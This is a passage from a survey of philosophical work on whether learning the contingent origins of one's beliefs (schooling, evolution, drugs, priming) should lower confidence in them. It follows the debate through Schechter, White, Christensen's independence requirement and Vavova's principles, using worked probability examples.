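Schechter also tests Elga's explanation of the unease. Suppose there are many coherent sets of standards on some subject, only one of them correct, and you believe that God implanted yours. In one version, God gave you the correct set because he wants people to know the truth. In the other, he picked a set by tossing coins. Schechter says the second version is much more unsettling, although in both you know that rival standards exist and have no independent reason to think yours are correct. Elga's account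 therefore can't explain the difference. Schechter's can, because only the first version explains why you got things right. That explanation wouldn't convince a doubter, but it is an explanation by your own standards, which Schechter thinks people want more than a proof against the sceptic.

Elga could accept the starting point, since he already says that people should live up to their own standards. Schechter adds that those standards include a dislike of unexplained luck. Unlike Elga, he concludes that in ordinary cases a person who makes such a discovery should become less confident, both in her reliability on the subject and in her beliefs about it. He does not say by how much, and he allows that a person's most fundamental rules of reasoning may be an exception. One argument for the exception is that a rule that told people not to trust it fully would be hard to follow rationally, so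 it may be impossible to have rational doubts about such rules. Schechter does not endorse this argument, partly because it suggests that nobody can rationally debate the basic rules of logic, but he finds it difficult to reject.

White answers the demand for an explanation with the example of a robot programmed at random. Nobody would expect such a robot to be reliable. But if its answers turn out to be right, it is reliable, and an observer who can see that they are right need not doubt them just because nothing explains the robot's success.

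Suppose that one random program in a million always answers yes-or-no questions correctly, and that the others do no better than guessing. A guesser has about one chance in a million of getting twenty questions right in a row. So after twenty right answers, the odds are roughly even that this robot has the reliable program. After forty, they are about a million to one in its favour. Good enough results can outweigh a very unpromising origin without explaining why the robot is reliable.

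However, the observer has to know the right answers without asking the robot. If the robot marked its own work, it would give itself forty out of forty whichever program it had. A person who examines standards she got by luck is in the same position as a robot marking its own work, at least where she has no other standards to use. So the example answers one part of Schechter's objection, that a reliable method needs an explanation before anyone may trust it, but it doesn't show how a person could find out that her own method is reliable.

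### Recognising Bermuda

White gives a similar reply to Street's Bermuda comparison, arguing that a sailor who let the wind and tides carry her boat can still recognise Bermuda when she gets there. Her poor chances of reaching it when she set out are no reason to doubt where she is once she has walked into Hamilton and read the signs. Similarly, a person who finds on reflection that cruelty is bad might be entitled to conclude that she has ended up with the right values, however unlikely that once was.

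He concedes that the case would be different if there were fake Bermudas, islands that would seem to the sailor exactly like the real one. Suppose the wind was equally likely to take her to any of a hundred islands, only one of which is Bermuda. If there are no fakes, she can recognize Bermuda by looking around. If five of the other islands are fakes and she sees what looks like Bermuda, the chance that she is there is one in six. If all the others are fakes, looking around doesn't help, and the chance remains one in a hundred.

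For a realist, then, much depends on how many sets of values would seem correct to the people who held them, and there appear to be quite a few. The bee-like creatures who consider it a duty to kill unproductive males might find this as obvious as people find the opposite. If the realist replies that people have reached the correct values and the bees only think they have, the fake Bermuda problem returns, because the bees could say the same. White's reply succeeds against the bare claim that people were unlikely to reach the correct values. It needs something more to answer the claim that people would feel they had reached them whatever values they ended up with, and one might look for that in his three cases about luck.

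### Lucky Moore and Lucky Russell

In the simplest case, Coin in the Head, something like a coin toss inside a person's head settles what she believes about a question. If her belief rests only on the toss, she has no grounds for keeping it once she learns about the toss. Few people would offer the merits reply here, because she never considered any merits.

Lucky Moore is named after the philosopher G. E. Moore, who held up his hands as proof that there is an external world. White has luck determine whether Moore's experience of his hands is genuine, much as Elga did with the overnight coin toss. Moore would have the same experience if he had been unlucky. If that experience is his only evidence, he can't tell from it whether he was lucky, so it seems he should not be sure the experience is genuine.

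In Lucky Russell, the luck affects reasoning instead of the senses. Bertrand Russell works through an argument and reaches a conclusion. Whether he reasons well or badly on any occasion is a matter of luck, and he feels equally certain either way. One could argue, exactly as with Moore, that this makes his certainty worthless and that he should give his conclusion a probability of a half.

White thinks this misidentifies Russell's evidence, which is the premises he reasoned from, not his feeling of being right. Suppose Russell knows that every member of a certain club plays chess and that Ann is a member, and concludes that Ann plays chess. Those two facts fully support the conclusion, and his feeling that the step is a good one adds nothing to that support. If he had to reason from the feeling, he would have to argue that he feels certain, that people who feel certain are usually right,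 and that Ann therefore probably plays chess. But this new argument may also feel right when it is not, so he would need to consult his feelings about it as well. At some point he has to reason from premises without first inspecting his own state of mind.

This is a real difference between Russell and Moore if Moore's evidence is only how things look to him, because the lucky and unlucky Moores then have the same evidence. But only the lucky Russell has premises that establish his conclusion, however convinced the unlucky one may be. This difference strengthens the merits reply considerably. When Cohen points to the arguments, he is giving his grounds, not reporting that the arguments felt good to him.

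### The betting problem

The trouble starts when Russell bets on his conclusions. On each round he can risk 2 to win 1, which is worth doing only if he is right more than two times in three. He feels certain every time, so he accepts every time. But he is right only half the time. He gains 1 on half the rounds and loses 2 on the other half, so his average result is

(0.5 × 1) − (0.5 × 2) = −0.5.

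After a hundred rounds he can expect to be down 50. Yet if his evidence consists of his premises, it is hard to fault any of the bets he won. In those rounds the premises did establish the conclusion, and anyone should be glad to risk 2 to win 1 on something they have established.

Russell can't choose to bet only when he has reasoned well, because his bad reasoning seems just as good to him. If he tried, he would make exactly the bets he makes now. Someone who could follow this rule would gain 1 every second round and never lose. Russell can either bet whenever he feels certain, and lose steadily, or decline and lose nothing, so he should decline if he knows his record.

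The betting problem suggests that good premises are not enough to make it reasonable for Russell to be certain once he knows how often he misjudges what follows from premises. White may still be right about what supports Russell's conclusions. Elga's pilot is in the same position as Russell. On her lucky flights the figures do show that she can reach Hawaii, but Elga still says she must not be confident. By Elga's test, Russell should lose confidence too, because luck has put him at risk of breaking his own rules of logic.

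The same calculation raises a problem for Elga's more lenient verdict on students who apply different standards perfectly. If a hundred Oxford students and a hundred Harvard students each risk 2 to win 1 on their own university's view of the distinction, and one view is right, a hundred students win 1 and a hundred lose 2. Together they lose 100, again an average of 0.5 each, though none of them has broken a rule he accepts. Each student can say that he is not an average student and has seen that Quine's arguments fail (or succeed). An outsider who knew only how confident they all were would not back any of them at those odds. The question is whether a student who has learned what the outsider knows may disregard it because he also knows the arguments.

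### What endorsement from within licenses

White is wary of the demand behind much of the worry about the origins of our beliefs. In words that Vavova quotes, a person must have "something independent of the reasoning" that led her to a belief in order to judge that she reached the truth. White finds this demand familiar from old sceptical arguments. If people must justify any reasoning with something else before relying on it, they must justify that too, and soon they may not rely on anything. He concludes that, to avoid a very general scepticism, it must sometimes be legitimate to "endorse our own reasoning from within".

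This seems right as an answer to the general demand, and it agrees with what Alston said about perception. It entitles Cohen to ignore a critic who says only that he has not proved, without using any philosophy he learned at Oxford, that Oxford taught him to do philosophy well. Nobody, including the critic, could prove this about their own education. It also entitles Cohen to draw conclusions from the arguments themselves, so if he has found that Quine's objections fail, he may believe that the distinction is sound without first establishing that he is reliable.

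But White concludes only that people may sometimes resist the demand for independent support, and he leaves them to work out when. Someone who learns that a hypnotist planted a belief in her cannot keep it by saying that she endorses it from within, and neither can the pilot. Both have a particular reason to think that something went wrong, which is more than the lack of a guarantee. The general sceptic gives nobody evidence of a particular fault, so a person can reject his demand and still think that such evidence calls for a response. Vavova similarly objects that White considers only the stricter of two possible rules. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many epistemologists think that evidence about one's own reasoning can rationally affect one's beliefs about the world.

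Endorsing one's own judgments from within is also a poor way to show that one's training was reliable. Suppose Cohen considers fifty questions on which Oxford and Harvard disagree, sides with Oxford on forty-eight, and concludes that Oxford trains people unusually well. Harman could do the same for Harvard. Each may perhaps stand by his judgment on each question, but the tally adds no support, because graduates of either university could arrive at such a score whether or not its teaching was any good. The arguments can at most give Cohen a conclusion about analyticity. He can then infer that he was lucky to go to Oxford, as Elga allows, but he can't use this to reassure someone who doubts the conclusion, and it shouldn't make him more confident of the conclusion himself.

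This also limits what Cohen can expect from other people. Harman may think that Cohen is reasonable to trust his own reading of Quine, yet have no reason to trust that reading himself. Defended in this way, the merits reply explains why a person may keep a belief, but it is unlikely to show anyone else that the belief is true unless they also go through the arguments and find them as good.

### Whether the worry is really about disagreement

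White thinks that origins are often harmless in themselves, and that Cohen found his disturbing because he had met people who disagreed with him. Intelligent philosophers at Harvard had read the same papers and rejected the distinction. That may well be a reason for doubt, but it would be one even if Cohen had never wondered why he believed what he did. On this view, any force the discovery about Oxford has comes from disagreement or some other familiar source of doubt.

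An obvious objection is that the problem remains without any actual disagreement. White imagines that Harvard has no graduate students, but that Cohen has good reason to think any students there would reject the distinction. He grants that this would still undermine Cohen's belief, and asks why. Cohen may know that professors can sway their students by less than rational means, or that able philosophers can make a strong case for a false view. Either way, Cohen is worried because thoughtful people who went through Harvard would end up disagreeing with him, so White says the worry is still about disagreement.

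Mogensen (2016), in *Contingency Anxiety and the Epistemology of Disagreement*, also defends this position. Some of the troubling cases seem to contain no disagreement, and facts about a person's background seem to be irrelevant on this view, but he argues that the view can deal with both difficulties. Vavova agrees that a disagreement can matter even when it is missing for an arbitrary reason, such as a university happening to admit nobody, but she does not accept that every worry about influences is therefore a worry about disagreement.

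White himself doubts that merely *possible* disagreement should trouble anyone, since somebody could disagree about anything. Vavova therefore asks why the possible Harvard students should matter when most possible dissenters do not. Even if every troubling influence did come with a possible dissenter, that correlation would not show that the dissenter causes the trouble. She thinks disagreement and influence are two kinds of evidence of error, and that they often point to different mistakes. When two people get different totals for a restaurant bill, one of them has probably slipped. When everyone from one school reaches one answer and everyone from another reaches the opposite, bias is a better explanation than a slip.

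Vavova's strongest cases are those in which everyone has the same bias. A dictator may have brainwashed a whole population, leaving nobody to disagree with him. Evolution may have distorted everybody's thinking in the same way, and if it had gone differently there might have been no creatures capable of disagreeing, in her words "perhaps because evolution quit at slugs". The lack of disagreement is not reassuring in either case. A defender of White could reply that the dictator's subjects should worry because they would have disagreed if he had left them alone. But suppose everyone in a village sets their watch by the church clock, and the sexton confesses that he set the clock by guesswork. The watches all agree, but the villagers should still doubt them because they have learned that nothing connected the clock to the actual time. They can see this without imagining a neighbour with a different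 watch.

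## 2010 to 2018: The demand to set suspect reasoning aside

Elga's pilot and White's unreliable Russell should both be less confident than their reasoning alone would make them, even when that reasoning is flawless. It is hard to see how they can do this, since each must reason further to weigh a warning about their own reasoning. David Christensen's answer is the independence requirement, the rule that a person must assess her reliability on a matter without using the reasoning that the warning calls into question. He defends it largely with an example about a drug.

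### The drug in the coffee

*Higher-Order Evidence* (Christensen 2010) describes a volunteer in an experiment on a drug that ruins people's reasoning about simple logic puzzles. It affects four in five people, who feel normal and understand the puzzles but nearly always get them wrong. The volunteer has watched videos of them insisting on absurd answers. After he drinks a coffee, the experimenters give him a practice question: if all bulls are fierce and Ferdinand is not a fierce bull, what must be true of Ferdinand? The volunteer is sure, correctly, that the only thing that follows is that Ferdinand is not a bull. The experimenters then tell him that the coffee contained the drug.

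Christensen thinks the volunteer should now be much less sure of his answer, even if he is one of the people the drug doesn't affect. Betting heavily on it would be unreasonable. If he had been working out a dose for a critically ill patient, he should ask a colleague to confirm the figure before writing the prescription, which makes sense only if he should doubt it. Christensen reports that people he has talked to disagree about the case. Some would put the volunteer's confidence at no more than 20%, some would leave it where it was, and others would choose something in between.

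The warning about the drug differs from ordinary evidence that weakens a case. Suppose a juror has seen clear footage of Jocko bragging about a murder. If she learns that Jocko has an identical twin, the footage supports his guilt less strongly for every juror. If she learns instead that somebody drugged her that morning, the footage supports his guilt as strongly as before, and a fellow juror who knows about the drug can remain certain. The difference is greater in the volunteer's case, because his premises entail his answer and no further fact can weaken an entailment.

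Christensen concludes that the volunteer must to some extent "bracket" his reasons, setting them aside even though nothing is wrong with them. The volunteer then has a conclusive reason, sees that it is conclusive, and still should not believe what it supports. Christensen calls evidence that puts someone in this position "rationally toxic", because whoever receives it will fall short of some ideal of rationality whatever they do. He accepts this result because the volunteer can't tell that he is one of the people whose reasoning is sound, and the same caution will protect those whose reasoning has gone wrong.

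### What one may still take into account

Christensen first stated the requirement as a rule about disagreements. Two friends often split restaurant bills in their heads, and when their answers have differed, each has been right equally often. This time one gets $43 and the other $45. In *Disagreement, Question-Begging and Epistemic Self-Criticism*, Christensen says the first friend may not dismiss the disagreement by reasoning that the answer is $43 and so the other must have made a mistake. In *On Acting as Judge in One's Own (Epistemic) Case*, Christensen (2018) extends the rule to cases where tiredness, bias or thin air may have affected a person's reasoning. In all these cases, she has to estimate how reliable she is likely to be on the matter, then adjust her confidence to fit. The requirement applies directly only to the estimate.

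The demand to set suspect reasoning aside still lets a person use facts *about* that reasoning. Suppose the first friend worked the bill out on paper, checked it and confirmed it several times on a calculator. The other seems to have done the same but gets a different answer, $45. Most people think the first friend can stay confident. Critics have taken this to refute the requirement, since his only reason to suspect her seems to be that her answer is wrong. Christensen replies that the first friend could have reached the same conclusion before seeing the bill. Two clear-headed people who check a simple sum that carefully almost never get different answers, so if they do, one of them is probably joking, drunk or only pretending to check. He can rule these out for himself but not for her. In the original case, the most likely explanation was an ordinary slip in mental arithmetic, which he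 couldn't rule out for himself.

Michael Arsenault and Zachary Irving think that people are sometimes entitled to rely on the reasoning itself. They imagine a mathematics test that contains decoys, wrong answers that look right at first. You spot what seems to be a decoy reached by counting a 2 twice, and your equally able friend chooses it. They think you may conclude that she counted the 2 twice. Christensen responds by keeping the mathematics the same but changing the test, so that correct answers that look like decoys are as common as real decoys. When you and your friend have differed in this way before, she has been right half the time. You can no longer dismiss her answer, although you could still say the same thing about the 2. So you were entitled to dismiss it in the original case because people who think they have spotted a decoy are usually right.

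The same test applies to the merits reply. When Cohen estimates how far to trust his training, he may count in his favour that he studied the arguments carefully, and Harman may do the same. But the requirement forbids Cohen to count the claim that Quine's arguments fail.

### Bootstrapping

Without some such rule, the volunteer could reassure himself very quickly. He could argue that Ferdinand is certainly not a bull, that this was the answer he gave, and that people affected by the drug hardly ever get such puzzles right, so he must be immune. Suppose affected people get one puzzle in a hundred right and immune people get them all right. If he counts his answer as correct, his probability of being immune rises from 0.2 to

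0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.01) = 0.96.

He has gone from 20% to 96% by answering one question and marking his own answer. The people in the videos argue the same way and become just as sure.

This is an example of bootstrapping, in which someone checks her answers using the method that produced them and counts each agreement as a success. Christensen points out that the volunteer's reasoning is not circular in either of the usual ways. The volunteer doesn't assume that he is immune, and the rules of logic he uses would be reliable whether or not he was. Christensen therefore thinks epistemology needs a further rule to exclude such reasoning.

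People can do the same thing with a rival. In *Reflection and Disagreement*, Elga (2006) considers someone who at first thinks an adviser's judgment is as good as her own. She notes where they disagree, attributes most of the mistakes to the adviser, and concludes that she is the better judge. Elga calls this absurd. Cohen would do much the same if he used his own verdicts to score Oxford against Harvard.

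But a long run of disagreements can sometimes discredit the other person. Christensen imagines that nearly all almanacs are 98% accurate but that one in a hundred is almost always wrong. You bought yours from an excellent publisher and know nothing about a stranger's. If the two almanacs disagree once, you should be much less sure of what yours says. If they disagree on seventeen facts in a row, one of them is almost certainly one of the bad ones, and you have good reason to think it isn't yours. You may then go back to trusting your almanac, even on the first fact, because you knew your publisher was excellent before you compared any entries. Cohen would need a comparable reason to think well of Oxford, one that didn't come from agreeing with what Oxford taught him.

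### How much a second check is worth

Going through an argument again can justifiably raise one's confidence in it. Christensen explains that even if the second reading retraces the same steps, getting the same result both times is new evidence that the first reading was free of slips. How much this helps depends on the kind of error one has to fear. A simple model, made for this reference with invented numbers, illustrates the difference.

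Ruth wants to know whether an argument is sound, meaning that its premises are true and its conclusion follows from them. Her prior is *p* = 0.5. There is a chance *t* = 0.3 that her upbringing gave her standards that will pass any argument for this conclusion. Otherwise, each of her checks passes every sound argument and a share *e* = 0.1 of unsound ones. A sound argument will therefore always pass. An unsound one will pass *n* times in a row if her standards are of the bad kind, or if they are good and she slips every time. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that the argument is sound after *n* passes is

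*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)(*t* + (1 − *t*)*e*ⁿ)).

| Passes | With a 30% risk of bad standards | With no such risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.91 |
| 2 | 0.765 | 0.99 |
| 3 | 0.769 | 0.999 |
| Very many | 0.77 | almost 1 |

A second check is very valuable if Ruth has only slips to worry about, but if her standards may be bad, most of the benefit comes from the first check, and no number of further checks will take her above 0.77. By then almost all the remaining doubt concerns her standards, which are the same in every check.

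A long run of passes raises the chance that her standards are bad from 0.3 to 0.46, because the argument always passes under bad standards but only about half the time under good ones. Someone who was bootstrapping would take the same passes as proof that her standards were excellent.

A second person would help Ruth more than a hundredth check of her own. If something else shaped Tom's standards, and he independently runs the same 30% risk, the chance that both of them have bad standards is 0.09. If each of them then passes the argument many times, the probability that it is sound rises to about 0.92. But if Ruth and Tom learned their standards from the same teacher, so that either both sets are bad or neither is, his agreement leaves the probability at 0.77. Ruth could also find out whether she ever rejects an argument for this conclusion. In the model, a single rejection proves that her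 standards are not of the bad kind, and two passes after that raise the probability to 0.99.

Real standards are rarely as crude as the model's. People who want a conclusion often reject the silliest arguments for it and accept the more respectable ones, so rejecting a few bad arguments would be weaker evidence than it is in the model. The model also assumes that slips on different occasions are independent, that a check never rejects a sound argument, and that whether Ruth's standards are bad is unrelated to whether this argument is sound. The least realistic assumption is that she knows *t*. She would have to estimate it, and her upbringing may have affected that estimate too.

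The same limit applies to someone who keeps finding an argument weak. Suppose there is a 30% chance that Ruth's standards reject every argument for the conclusion, and that otherwise each check rejects all unsound arguments and one sound argument in ten. One rejection lowers the probability of soundness from 0.5 to 0.27 and a second lowers it to 0.235, but further rejections can't lower it below 0.23. An unsound argument can have a true conclusion, so even a justified rejection would not show that the conclusion is false.

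White would probably object that the model uses the wrong evidence, the fact that Ruth passed the argument. He said of Lucky Russell that a person's evidence is the premises, not the verdict. If Ruth has understood a sound argument, she has better grounds than having passed it twice, and need not stop at 0.77. Christensen partly agrees. If you work out that your share of the bill is $43, noticing that you got $43 gives you no extra reason to believe it, though learning that your friend got $43 does.

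But Christensen also thinks that a person with reason to doubt her reasoning should consider herself as a measuring device. She should ask how likely a claim is to be true, given that somebody like her arrived at it, and her final confidence should reflect the answer. The 0.77 is one such answer, and it is clearly the right figure for an outsider who knows the risk and hears only that Ruth found the argument sound many times. White may be right that Ruth herself can do better if her standards are good, but she will take his advice just as readily if they are bad.

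### Whether the rule discards good evidence

The philosopher Thomas Kelly objects that Christensen's approach lets facts about people's opinions swamp the evidence those opinions were about. He imagines two equally able people with the same evidence, which in fact supports a probability of 0.2 for some claim. One, Right, gives it 0.2, and the other, Wrong, gives it 0.8. If they split the difference, both end at 0.5, even though only Right judged the evidence well. The problem is worse if Wrong instead starts at 0.7 and meets Wronger, who is at 0.9. Both move to 0.8, but simply meeting seems much too easy a way for them to become rational.

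Christensen replies that the requirement concerns the proper response to one piece of evidence, the disagreement, and doesn't undo every other mistake a person has made. Wrong and Wronger have responded properly to each other, but the evidence they misread still gives them reason to come down to 0.2. Right's move to 0.5 is rational because the disagreement, though misleading, was real evidence. This answers the charge that the original evidence no longer matters, but Right has still abandoned a correct assessment, as the volunteer did.

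Kelly also doubts that anyone needs a special rule. In his view, a person should believe what her total evidence supports, and that evidence may no longer support her belief once an expert contradicts her. Christensen replies with an example of two mathematics tests that both include the problem 2.5 × (9 − 3).

- In a multiple-choice test, the examiners assigned the right answers to five letters at random. Before reading the problem, you give answer C, which is 15, a probability of 0.2. You then do the sum and become almost certain that C is right.
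- In a test with blanks to fill in, you do the sum and are almost certain that the answer is 15. You then learn that you have taken a drug under which you get only 20% of such sums right. Your confidence falls to about 0.2.

In both tests, you have a statistic of 20% and a calculation that is conclusive if correct. The calculation overrides the statistic in the multiple-choice test but not after the drug. The independence requirement explains this difference because it stops you from relying fully on the calculation when you have reason to think you calculate badly. "Follow your total evidence" doesn't explain it. The argument is convincing if one agrees that confidence should fall in the drug case, but someone who would stay certain about Ferdinand will see no difference to explain.

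In *Higher‐Order Evidence and the Limits of Defeat* (2014), Lasonen-Aarnio gives a more technical reason for staying certain. She argues that if such warnings count, correct rules of belief will sometimes conflict, so that a person ought both to believe something and to suspend judgment about it. Christensen accepts that ideals can conflict here but thinks there can still be a best response, as there can be when keeping a promise conflicts with relieving someone's suffering.

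*Instrumentalism and Higher Order Defeat* describes another difficulty for Bayesian accounts of how people should revise their beliefs. Before take-off, a pilot would say that certain readings on her dials make it likely that she has enough fuel, whether or not she is later short of oxygen, because the state of her brain has no effect on the tank. If her beliefs in the air should follow that judgment, then when she sees those readings she should stay confident and ignore a warning that she may be short of oxygen. Anyone who thinks she should lose confidence has to depart from the standard account or change how it describes her situation. According to *More Hope for Conciliationism*, a recent paper on disagreement, it is still an open question whether evidence of this kind should affect people's beliefs about the world at all.

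### How much reasoning to set aside

Even supporters of the requirement find it hard to say what it covers. Brauer, in *Disagreement, the Independence Thesis, and the Value of Repeated Reasoning*, observes that "the reasoning behind your initial belief" could mean one particular episode of thinking or a whole type of reasoning. Han van Wietmarschen argued that in ordinary disagreements it means the episode, because a friend's different answer suggests only that you made a mistake this time. You could then work through the problem again. Christensen answers with the case of a pilot who sees from her altimeter that she is probably short of oxygen before she has calculated anything. No past episode is in doubt, so the warning must apply to any reasoning she might do from the dials. Cohen's doubt about Oxford similarly applies to his future readings of Quine as well as his past ones.

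On the broader reading, it is hard to know how much reasoning to set aside. In a dispute over a restaurant bill, it is fairly clear which steps are in question. But suppose Dora thinks that volcanoes killed the dinosaurs and Esa, who is just as well informed, thinks it was a meteor. Dora's view rests on much geology, biology and astronomy, and if she had to set all of it aside, she might have nothing left to judge either of them by.

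Christensen suggests that Dora should set aside whatever her evidence directly indicates about the volcanoes, but keep the fact that someone with her training and record formed this opinion. He illustrates how this might work with a doctor who uses a blood test to rule out two diseases, one by a simple inference and the other by complicated statistics. She then learns that she has taken a drug that affects only complicated statistical thinking. She sets aside what the test shows about both diseases and asks how often someone in her condition would be right about each. Such a person would nearly always be right about the disease ruled out by the simple inference, so the doctor regains her confidence about that one but not about the other.

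Even so, someone could challenge almost everything you believe. Christensen describes a man in a foil hat who believes that Elvis appeared in his waffle and told him that only people in foil hats can think straight. If you set aside everything the man disputes, you have very little left to show that you are saner than he is. Christensen replies that you need to revise your beliefs only to the extent that you have good independent reason to think the man is as reliable as you are, and you have no such reason either. Vavova's Good Independent Reason Principle later made a similar claim. Christensen also suspects that people are entitled by default to some trust in their own thinking, before they have any evidence about how reliable it is.

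The hardest cases for the requirement arise when the same influence affects both a person's opinion and her estimate of her own reliability. Christensen imagines Isaac, who loathes his country's president and is convinced that the man is a habitual liar. Isaac realises that his loathing may have distorted this judgment. But it could also distort his estimate of how large the distortion is, and his opinion of the people who disagree with him. Presumably he should lower his confidence further to allow for that. He must then ask how well he is making that allowance, and Christensen is not sure where the doubts would end. Christensen also imagines a drug that damages people's ability to respond to warnings about drugs, and admits that he has no idea what someone who had taken it should believe.

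Cohen may be in Isaac's position. If Oxford taught him how clear a concept must be before philosophers may use it, he can set aside the verdict on Quine he reached by that standard. He would then have to estimate how reliable an Oxford-trained philosopher is on such questions, but his idea of good philosophical work may also come from Oxford. Christensen finds this kind of problem more threatening than the alleged counterexamples. He suspects the greatest danger to the requirement is that nobody will find a precise version that can handle such questions. He is convinced that some version is necessary, and he very much hopes that "it's not also impossible".

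### If several standards are rational

The independence requirement matters only once a person has some reason to doubt her reasoning. Schoenfield's *Permission to Believe* defends a permissivism that gives Cohen a way to deny that he has such a reason. If Oxford and Harvard each taught a rational set of standards, going to Oxford by chance did not put his rationality at risk.

Vavova sees two attractions in this view. It removes one source of sceptical worry, since people who disagree need not conclude that one of them is irrational. It also fits how people talk about hard cases. Gideon Rosen thinks it should be obvious that the members of a divided jury may all be reasonable, as may scientists who disagree about what killed the dinosaurs. It would be odd to insist that because Quine and Strawson disagreed, one of them must have been irrational.

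Vavova replies that permissivism protects only people who follow their own standards. A person may count consistency among her standards and still end up with inconsistent beliefs through bias, poor memory or wishful thinking. If she learns that one of these has influenced her, she has evidence that she is irrational by her own standards, however many other sets of standards are rational. Only an extreme permissivism, on which any response to any evidence is rational, could remove this worry, and it would do so by making it impossible to get evidence of irrationality. Few permissivists hold such a view.

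Schoenfield agrees about Cohen. She thinks permissive cases are generally safe from worries about irrelevant influences, but that his may be an exception, because Oxford may have led him to reason in ways that conflict with his other beliefs and standards. Elga called this "Same Standards", where students trust the local experts more than their own rules allow. One would expect the split between Oxford and Harvard if each university had taught a reasonable set of standards and its students had applied them well, but also if the students had merely been too impressed by their teachers. Permissivism would reassure Cohen only if he had some reason to believe the first explanation, and he can't get that reason from finding Quine's arguments weak, since he would find them weak in either case.

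## 2014 to 2018: Vavova on evidence of error and lack of proof

A person who sets her suspect reasoning aside, as Christensen asks, may find nothing left that bears on whether she is right. By default, she can then either keep the belief until she has a reason against it or give it up until she has a reason for it. Street came to rely on the second, stricter default when she defended her argument about evolution. Vavova argued in *Debunking Evolutionary Debunking* (2014) that this default would require people to give up nearly everything they believe.

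### Why perception would fail too

Under the principle Vavova calls No Good, a person cannot rationally keep a belief unless she has good reason to think it true. Street applies it to two people who believe that Hayes was the twentieth president, one because he learned it at school and the other because a hypnotist planted the idea. Competent teachers try to teach true history, but hypnotists usually have other aims, so the hypnotist's victim has no reason to think his belief is true. Street thinks evolution is like a careless hypnotist, because it favoured useful judgments about value whether or not they were true.

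Parfit replied, much like Enoch, that the beliefs evolution favoured are mostly correct, since pain really is bad. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, discussing a similar case, was content to call such a match between belief and truth luck. Vavova agrees with Street that these replies assume what is in question. She compares them to a dogmatist who knows that *p*, infers that any evidence against *p* must be misleading, and ignores it. Moon disagrees in *Debunking Morality*, drawing on a parallel debate in the philosophy of religion to argue that moral realists may appeal to some of their moral beliefs without begging the question.

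To reject Parfit's reply, Street has to require that a good reason be independent, meaning that it doesn't presuppose any of the beliefs in question. Vavova applies this reading of No Good to perception. As Alston had pointed out, nobody can check all the senses at once without relying on some of them, so under No Good, people shouldn't believe anything they have learned through the senses. That includes biology, so Street would have to give up the theory of evolution.

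The argument does not need evolutionary theory. It works because nobody can vouch for all her beliefs of a given kind without relying on any of them, and this would be just as true if humans had never evolved. If nobody is justified in believing anything, Vavova writes, "it is the end of the world and everything is awful", but that is not a special problem for value realists.

Katzke's *Debunking Debunking's Debunkers* quotes a passage in which Parfit makes much the same point. A whimsical despot demands that we show a clock to be right without assuming anything about the correct time. We can't, but our failure isn't evidence that the clock is wrong. The villagers whose sexton confessed to setting the church clock by guesswork do have evidence against their clock.

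Vavova therefore recommends a weaker principle, which she calls Good: a person cannot rationally keep a belief if she has good reason to think it mistaken. Beliefs are then acceptable by default, so Street has to supply evidence that human values are wrong. In *The Limits of Rational Belief Revision* (2021), Vavova posed a dilemma about whether Street could do this without assuming anything about what is valuable.

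### The puppy and the email

*Irrelevant Influences*, which appeared online in 2016 and in print in 2018, applies the same thought to ordinary beliefs. In the case Vavova calls Primed, a volunteer in an experiment watches a short video and then reads data on whether pet therapy helps chronically ill old people. She knows nothing about the subject, but the data strike her as overwhelming, and she takes a puppy home for her grandmother. The experimenters then email her to say that they had put subliminal cues in the video for half the participants, to push them towards a particular reading of the data. Everyone in that half adopted that reading and found the data compelling. The experimenters cannot say which half she was in, but they warn her that she may be overconfident.

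She may have been in the half that wasn't primed and read the data correctly. But she can't answer the email by reasoning that pet therapy works, that she believes it works, and that she was therefore lucky enough not to be primed. That would be a very poor answer, even though she did look at the data and can say what convinced her.

An experimenter who finds the same data convincing can reasonably say, "How lucky that I wasn't primed!" It's possible that she was primed too, but she has no reason to think so, whereas the volunteer has learned that there was a 50% chance of having been primed.

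Some invented figures show how much this matters. Suppose that people who read such data without hidden cues judge them correctly nine times in ten, and people with the cues only five times in ten. The experimenter can expect to be right with a probability of about 0.9. The volunteer's figure is

(0.5 × 0.9) + (0.5 × 0.5) = 0.7.

Vavova adds that a 70% chance of priming should worry the volunteer more than a 30% chance. On these figures, the volunteer would be right with a probability of 0.62 if the chance of priming were 70%, and 0.78 if it were 30%.

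The chance that she was primed may be even higher than 50%. Suppose she learns that the cues favoured pet therapy, and that only one in five participants was convinced without them. Everyone with the cues was convinced, so five convinced participants had the cues for every one who didn't. Since she was convinced, the chance that the experimenters primed her is five in six. She might have offered her strong conviction as a defence, but it is evidence that she was primed.

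Vavova imagines two conversations over coffee to separate this kind of doubt from the sceptic's. In the first, a friend remarks that you might both be brains in vats, which is only a possibility. In the second, which is much like Elga's overnight coin toss, the friend confesses to tossing a coin yesterday to decide whether to put your brain in a vat, so there is an even chance that it is in one. If the news about Oxford is more like the confession than the remark, then, as Elga thought, it does more than make an old sceptical worry vivid.

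### Two principles

Vavova states the rule she draws from these cases alongside the rule she thinks White was right to fear:

- **Good Independent Reason Principle:** to the extent that a person has good independent reason to think herself mistaken about *p*, she must revise her confidence in *p* accordingly, so far as she can.
- **No Independent Reason Principle:** to the extent that a person lacks good independent reason to think herself *not* mistaken about matters like *p*, she must revise her confidence in *p* accordingly, so far as she can.

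A reason is independent if it relies neither on *p* nor on the arguments and evidence for *p*. The word "accordingly" doesn't specify the direction of the correction, because someone who doesn't know which way an influence pushed her doesn't know which way to correct. It doesn't specify the amount either. Vavova compares this to giving to charity, where a person may be sure that she should give without knowing whether she has a weak reason to give a lot or a strong reason to give a little.

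In 2014 Vavova mostly used "mistaken" to mean that a belief is false. In 2018 she also uses it to cover being irrational, unreliable, incoherent or overconfident. The wider meaning is useful when an influence is unrelated to the truth but doesn't favour error either. If a coin toss settled someone's opinion on a yes-or-no question, the opinion has an even chance of being right. That is hardly a reason to think it false, but it is an excellent reason to think the person is overconfident if they feel sure.

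The two principles differ even if "mistaken" has the wider meaning that includes "unreliable". One could object that, on this meaning, having no reason to trust a belief's source is already a reason to think the belief mistaken. But the Good Independent Reason Principle requires a person to have learned something that counts against the belief. A man who cannot remember where he learned that Canberra is the capital of Australia has learned nothing of this kind. He would if he discovered that a computer had chosen the city for him at random from a list of twenty, since such a computer will be wrong nineteen times in twenty.

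The No Independent Reason Principle has the same fault as No Good. Sceptics design scenarios so that nothing independent remains, and anyone who had to rule them out independently would have to give up all their beliefs. White concluded that people must sometimes endorse their own reasoning from within. Vavova thinks they can avoid general scepticism with a smaller concession, by rejecting the demand for independent support while still taking independent evidence of error seriously.

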